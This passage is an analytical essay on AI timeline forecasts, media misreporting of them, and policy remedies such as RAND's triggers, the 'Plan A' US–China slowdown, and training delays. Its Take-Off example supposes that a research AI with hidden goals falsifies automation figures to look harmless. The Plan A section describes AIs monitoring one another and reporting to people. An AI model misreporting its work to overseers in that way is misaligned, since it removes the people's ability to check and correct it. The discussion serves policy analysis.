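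Forecasters also react to the same evidence. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that many people reconsidered their timelines after METR's report on Anthropic. They included the AI Futures Project and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

Agreement after such a report is worth less than it appears. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two of their errors is r, averaging them is worth:

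equivalent number of independent forecasts = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With a correlation of 0.8, five forecasts are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Adding more forecasters would never raise the total above 1.25.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, notes that the AI Futures Project and much of the AI safety community assume that once AI surpasses human AI researchers, more AI research will be enough to make it surpass experts in nearly every other field. People with longer timelines often think this second step also needs data from those fields, which would be slow to collect. METR studied only the automation of AI research, so its report provides no evidence about the second step. Tadepalli, who had earlier largely endorsed METR's findings, considers this data bottleneck plausible but has not studied it enough to be sure.

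This strengthens the case for independent validation. Sarma and colleagues point out that most influential forecasting models come from a single person or team, and that nobody systematically tries to reproduce them. titotal's review of the first *AI 2027* model shows how useful such checks can be. Outside reviewers can find faulty code and show which assumptions determine the date. But they can't supply data that companies keep secret, and reviewers from the same small community may share the original modelers' assumptions.

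### "Pushed back to 2034"

In January 2026, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast. The *Guardian* story gave 2027 as the original date for autonomous coding and 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. It explained that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors had expected it to take longer. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called 2027 a central estimate. In October, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) simplified the story further, stating that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034.

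The earlier date was the year Kokotajlo thought most likely for AGI, and the later one was for superintelligence, a higher bar. Neither was his median for AGI at the time. The AI Futures Project explained in a correction published in late January that newspapers had also mistaken the default forecast on its website, which used Lifland's estimates, for Kokotajlo's view.

| | Old date | New date | Delay |
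|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI, according to Voss | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |
| Kokotajlo's actual median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
| Lifland's actual median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years |

The headlines were right that the forecasts had moved later. In November 2025, Kokotajlo had written that events were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. The group is also partly to blame for the confusion, since it put 2027 in the title and, as it admits, did not report its medians very prominently.

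However, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of the story's authors in April 2025, gave Kokotajlo's median as 2028. It suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was roughly a one-in-five chance that events would move at least that quickly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published the same month, compared estimates of the same kind. Its author's most likely year for humanity to lose control was 2028, while the story's date was late 2027.

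The AI Futures Project emailed every publication named in its correction. Its staff say only one replied, and that one denied making a mistake. Specialists can make the same mistake as journalists. Sarma and colleagues write in a footnote that Kokotajlo moved his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025, and the post they cite appears to be the correction itself.

The 2034 date was badly outdated by October. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo had already brought his median for the Automated Coder forward by more than a year, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much that he cut the 80% time horizon he thought the milestone required from three years to one. Four weeks after Voss's article, the group predicted that an intelligence explosion would probably begin in 2027.

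### Wrong or incomplete

An objection shows that a forecast is wrong if accepting it should change the forecast's probabilities. titotal's criticism of the growth rate in the first *AI 2027* model does this, because the date depended on that rate. The slow progress of 2025 does too. The AI Futures Project calculated that if progress continued at 65% of the story's pace, the takeoff would come between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of during 2027. If Buterin is right that people can use AI to defend themselves, the chance that AI kills everyone should fall, but the date of AGI need not change.

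GO-Science's scenarios barely cover loneliness, which makes them incomplete but not false. Leaving out the possibility of an AI winter also makes RAND's analysis less complete, but it would make a numerical timeline wrong. If a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance by 2032 and has overlooked a 20% chance of a winter that would rule it out, the correct figure is 48%.

A conflict of interest is a reason to check a forecast, but it does not show that the forecast is wrong, and neither does a misleading headline.

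Tadepalli's objection could matter most for forecasts of AGI by 2030. If automating all white-collar work requires years of data from outside AI research, Lifland and colleagues overestimate the chance that this will happen before 2028, even if they are right that AI will automate AI research in 2027.

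## From forecasts to remedies

Besides objecting to how forecasts frame the question, critics often complain that the forecasts offer few remedies. A reader may learn that AI could take most office jobs or escape human control within a few years, but not who should respond, how, by when and at what cost.

The complaint is accurate for several of the best-known works. The OECD offers its four paths as a baseline for discussing policy and proposes no policies itself. GO-Science leaves new British policies out of its scenarios. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that their only goal for *AI 2027* was "predictive accuracy", although a reader could easily take the slowdown ending as advice.

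Forecasts and remedies are worth keeping apart. A department can't use a scenario that assumes a retraining scheme will succeed to find out whether its own scheme would work. A forecaster who is campaigning for a treaty also has a motive to make the danger look closer than it is. And people who accept the same forecast may want different remedies. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a government official and a venture capitalist, who may weigh security against innovation differently.

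GO-Science tells departments how to look for remedies. The first of its six recommended actions, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, is to ask how a team would meet its objectives in each scenario. This leaves the work to people who know the policy area and control its budget. But unless a department publishes its results, everyone else learns about the dangers and not the remedies.

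Other scenario projects do end in advice, but it can be too general to help a minister decide what to fund. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance*, for example, recommends that governments hire more technical experts, make policy faster and add specific numbers to their scenario exercises.

Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes a more practical method. In July 2026, 46 people from AI companies, trade unions, civil society and international organisations met in Washington to consider two very different economic futures. They worked backwards from both to find actions worth taking in 2026 whichever came true. The method doesn't require agreement on a timeline, but it favours modest measures because it rules out drastic ones that would help in only one of the futures.

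### RAND's recommendations and triggers

Sarma and colleagues make eight recommendations. They address the first three mainly to American policymakers and the rest to a wider group.

| Recommendation | Who would act |
|---|---|
| Use forecasts to build scenarios, not as single dates to plan around | US government |
| Prepare contingency plans, with triggers for reassessing them | US government |
| Ask how each decision would change the forecast | US government |
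| Bring in more methods and disciplines, such as econometrics and history | Research funders |
| Test influential models independently | Universities, civil society, governments |
| Pay for continual testing of AI outside the companies that build it | Governments and charities |
| Track many indicators in real time | Forecasting platforms and research groups |
| Measure how much AI research AI is doing, in a standard way | AI companies |

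Five of the eight proposals would improve forecasting, so they would reduce danger only if someone acts on the better forecasts. Sarma and colleagues list them in their summary without deadlines or budgets.

Real-time tracking is easy to justify, because an annual assessment would be too slow if AI transforms society in the late 2020s. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon grows tenfold between annual reports. Proponents of real-time tracking suggest working more like quantitative traders, who update constantly from many imperfect signals.

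AI companies are best placed to measure their own use of AI in research, but each may be reluctant to be the first to disclose it. A high figure could attract regulators, damage the company's reputation or help its competitors. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the companies make voluntary commitments together, or that governments broker agreements to share the information.

They also give two examples of triggers: AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Either would require governments to revise plans based on a long timeline.

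By one measure, AI has nearly reached the software trigger. At that rate, METR's time horizon for a 50% success rate on tidy tasks would reach three working weeks by about March 2027. On OpenAI's own research work, the horizon is just under three hours, and at METR's older doubling time of 131 days it would not reach three weeks until the second half of 2028.

The research trigger depends just as much on how people measure it. Anthropic counted the work that Claude led, and by that measure AI was about halfway to the threshold in August. Google counted code changes instead and found that people were still involved in most of them. A government that adopted these triggers would have to specify the test, the success rate and who decides whether AI has passed. It would also need to decide in advance what to do if AI passes, since a reassessment could take months.

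### Writing out how a policy would play out

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes that anyone who recommends a policy test it by writing a plausible, detailed story in which it makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether everyone involved is acting in their own interests. Scenario scrutiny is meant to find the weak points in one plan, whereas GO-Science uses scenario planning to explore many futures.

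Some proposals have little content. For example, a writer who has to describe the first meeting of a project for "democratic, multinational development of AGI" may find that there is no plan behind the phrase. Other proposals, such as retraining workers, rest on a bad analogy. Retraining helped after earlier waves of automation because workers could move to other jobs, but AGI might be able to do those jobs as well.

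The test also exposes plans that stop too early. If America builds AGI a year before China, it has to decide how to use that year, with options ranging from sabotaging Chinese projects to doing nothing and enjoying the economic growth. A law that makes AI companies liable for harm might prevent some reckless launches, but it would do little in the *AI 2027* story, where a company has to choose between using a suspicious model and losing its lead to China.

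The group found a flaw in its own plans this way. It wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before AI could replace human programmers, but realised that much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist yet. It then added a crash programme to develop the technology.

A plan that passes the test can still be a bad one. The AI Futures Project compares the requirement to asking builders for blueprints and cost estimates before awarding a contract, which rules out some bids but doesn't determine the winner. It also warns that a detailed story can make its author overconfident, take too long for a busy official to read, and draw attention to trivial details.

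A bigger problem is that whoever writes a plan usually also decides how its opponents behave. Tabletop exercises reduce this problem by having different people play the companies and governments, but the players may still be more rational than real leaders. One reader objected that governments often act on impulse, so a plan shouldn't assume they will follow their interests.

### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, a year-by-year story in which governments delay superintelligence by a decade. The group recommends this delay and predicts what would follow from it. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted.

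The core of the plan is an agreement that neither country could easily break. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the project, explains how it would work:

1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies design and a few factories make.
2. They trace existing chips through sales records and the enormous power use of large data centres. The group estimates that they could find 98.5%.
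3. They move those chips to licensed data centres, where each side can inspect the other's work.

They also open up their research. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, calls this the main mechanism for deciding what to regulate. Roughly, everyone can see whatever an AI researcher can see and run any experiment a researcher can run. If one country dislikes what a company is doing, the two can discuss it and perhaps ban it.

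| Date | What happens in the plan |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China make the agreement |
| Early 2030s | Companies train better AI, up to a limit that both countries raise together |
| Mid-2030s | Progress pauses at AI about as capable as the most brilliant people |
| About 2040 | Governments give AI they trust the final say over powers such as launching nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows soon afterwards |

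During the pause, a huge number of AIs work on alignment. They stay in secure data centres, where AIs from other companies and countries watch them and report anything suspicious to people. These precautions are meant to prevent harm even if some of the AIs have bad goals. The group does not think they would contain a superintelligence, so it would not build one until alignment is solved.

The plan does not delay superintelligence for longer, because agreements break down. New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years by Astral Codex Ten's count. Chips also improve, so a dangerous AI might eventually need only a small, easily hidden computer.

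Hidden chips create another deadline. The group calculates that a country that concealed 1.5% of its chips would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion. This estimate depends heavily on slowing research into algorithms. If better algorithms kept halving the compute needed every eight months, as they did until 2023, then after four years the hidden 1.5% could do as much as the country's whole stock could at the start. Open research makes cheating easier to spot, but it would also give a secret project the latest methods, so the bans on dangerous research have to work.

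Unlike most scenarios, the plan has a cost estimate. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise an interview in which Kokotajlo put the cost of verification in the single-digit billions of dollars, plus 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre. For a hypothetical $50 billion data centre, the added cost would be $50 million to $500 million. The estimate is small compared with what companies already spend, but it excludes the profits they would lose by moving more slowly.

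The group's estimate of the benefits is much harder to believe. In the story, a dividend for every citizen rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, a 64-fold increase. If growth were far slower, the agreement could still prevent a disaster, but voters and companies would be harder to persuade that a slowdown leaves everyone richer.

### Objections to Plan A

In the story, other countries follow their own interests, but America makes only good decisions. The group argues that China could plausibly agree because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement for China, but it assumes without argument that America would act wisely. One reader of the launch post pointed out that a president who feared both superintelligence and the AI companies might take over the companies, which seems at least as likely as a carefully negotiated treaty.

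Tom Davidson, whose earlier model of AI-driven research influenced the group's own, objects that the plan accumulates "dry tinder". It lets countries build huge numbers of chips but stops companies from using them to improve AI quickly. If the agreement collapsed, those chips could be redirected to AI research and set off a faster takeoff than the one the plan had prevented. In *Plan A*, a post on further research, Larsen (2026) suggests a version that limits compute instead of algorithms. This would leave fewer chips to redirect and be easier to enforce, but it would presumably also give up some of the promised growth.

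A commenter on Astral Codex Ten wanted more discussion of what happens if self-improvement stalls on its own. In that case, a slowdown would delay useful technology when there was no intelligence explosion to prevent. The commenter also saw other dangers, such as a few people gaining extreme power, so the agreement might still have some value.

Larsen argues that nobody has publicly worked through a rival plan in nearly as much depth. That depth makes Plan A easier to criticise, which is an advantage, but it doesn't make it the best plan. A remedy also has to be likely enough to be adopted. Suppose Plan A would remove 80% of a danger but has a 5% chance of adoption, while a modest law would remove 8% and has a 50% chance. On average, each would remove 4%. Larsen accepts part of this point and would like to see scenarios for less desirable plans that governments could adopt more easily.

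### One policy in three futures

The same kind of test works for smaller policies. As an invented example using three of GO-Science's futures, suppose that in 2027 Britain requires every company that sells advanced AI there to report each quarter what share of its AI research is done by AI. If the industry average exceeds 50%, ministers must review their plans. Measurement and enforcement cost £30 million a year.

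In Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code by 2030, but progress slows after 2028. If companies count lines of code, the average could pass 50% just as progress is slowing, and ministers would prepare for a takeoff that isn't coming. Google's experience in 2026 showed that AI can write most of a company's code without speeding up its progress. The law would be more useful if companies also had to report how fast their models were improving. If the share of automated research were high but the rate of progress were falling, the government would have good evidence that it could avoid expensive emergency measures. Reporting would burden small developers most, so the law should probably exempt them.

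In Transformation Economy, firms begin replacing remote workers on a large scale in 2029. AI companies would probably automate much of their own research before then, so the reports could give the employment department some warning. The warning would be imprecise, because AI might need years of extra data to learn other jobs. The law would also be hard to enforce, because two American companies supply most users and Britain could hardly ban them if they refused to report. An American law would work much better. Neither law would help displaced workers unless the government had also prepared something like temporary wage support.

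Early warning would be most valuable in Take-Off, but the law would work worst there. If research moved ten times as fast as normal, the three months between reports would cover two and a half years of progress at the normal rate. The AI doing the research might also compile the figures, and in this scenario it has hidden goals and a reason to make the figures look harmless. Officials already dismiss warnings, and a published figure could encourage China to go faster.

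These failures suggest a different law. It would require monthly reports on automation and the rate of progress, with people from outside the company doing the measuring. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that all leading AI companies give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) supports this proposal. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, so monthly reports would need evaluators who worked there permanently. The law should also set an automatic consequence for crossing the threshold, because ministers might not act in time.

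### What a six-week delay achieves

One possible consequence is a mandatory wait, and forecasters have estimated how much time it would gain. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must improve AI more slowly so that safety work can keep up. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the delay is at least six weeks and that no particular incident prompted it. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from work on advancing its models to projects such as alignment.

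Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect. In the model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is probably small mainly because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the new model starts late but benefits from better methods.

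Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) separately ran the same group's takeoff model to estimate how much such waits would delay superintelligence.

| Measure | Milestone | Median or estimated delay | Estimate by |
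|---|---|---|---|
| One training run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | AI fully automates AI research | 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI automates nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI fully automates AI research | 2 months | Lifland |
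| 60- to 90-day wait | AI automates nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

A 14-day wait does more than a six-week delay because it applies to every new model, so its effects accumulate. The effect is still limited because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's estimates for the longer wait also generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

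Amodei hoped that slowing down would gain "even an extra year or two". In Gould and Bostock's results, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 2.6 days per day of waiting, and a 60-day wait by 2.1. At the 60-day rate, a year's delay would require a wait of nearly six months. It would probably require a longer one, because the benefit per day seems to shrink as waits get longer.

Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they are not independent, and Lifland describes the uncertainty as high. The estimates are more useful for comparing measures than for predicting exact delays. A training pause that lets research continue would have to last much longer than six weeks to affect timelines much.

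Anthropic said the delay would also let it protect its models better against theft and improve their alignment. If the extra staff succeed at this, the delay could reduce the danger considerably even though dangerous capabilities arrive only a few days later. The model's output is a number of days, so it can't show whether they will succeed.

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an agreement like Plan A. If China seemed determined to race regardless, Lifland would have America resume development, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.
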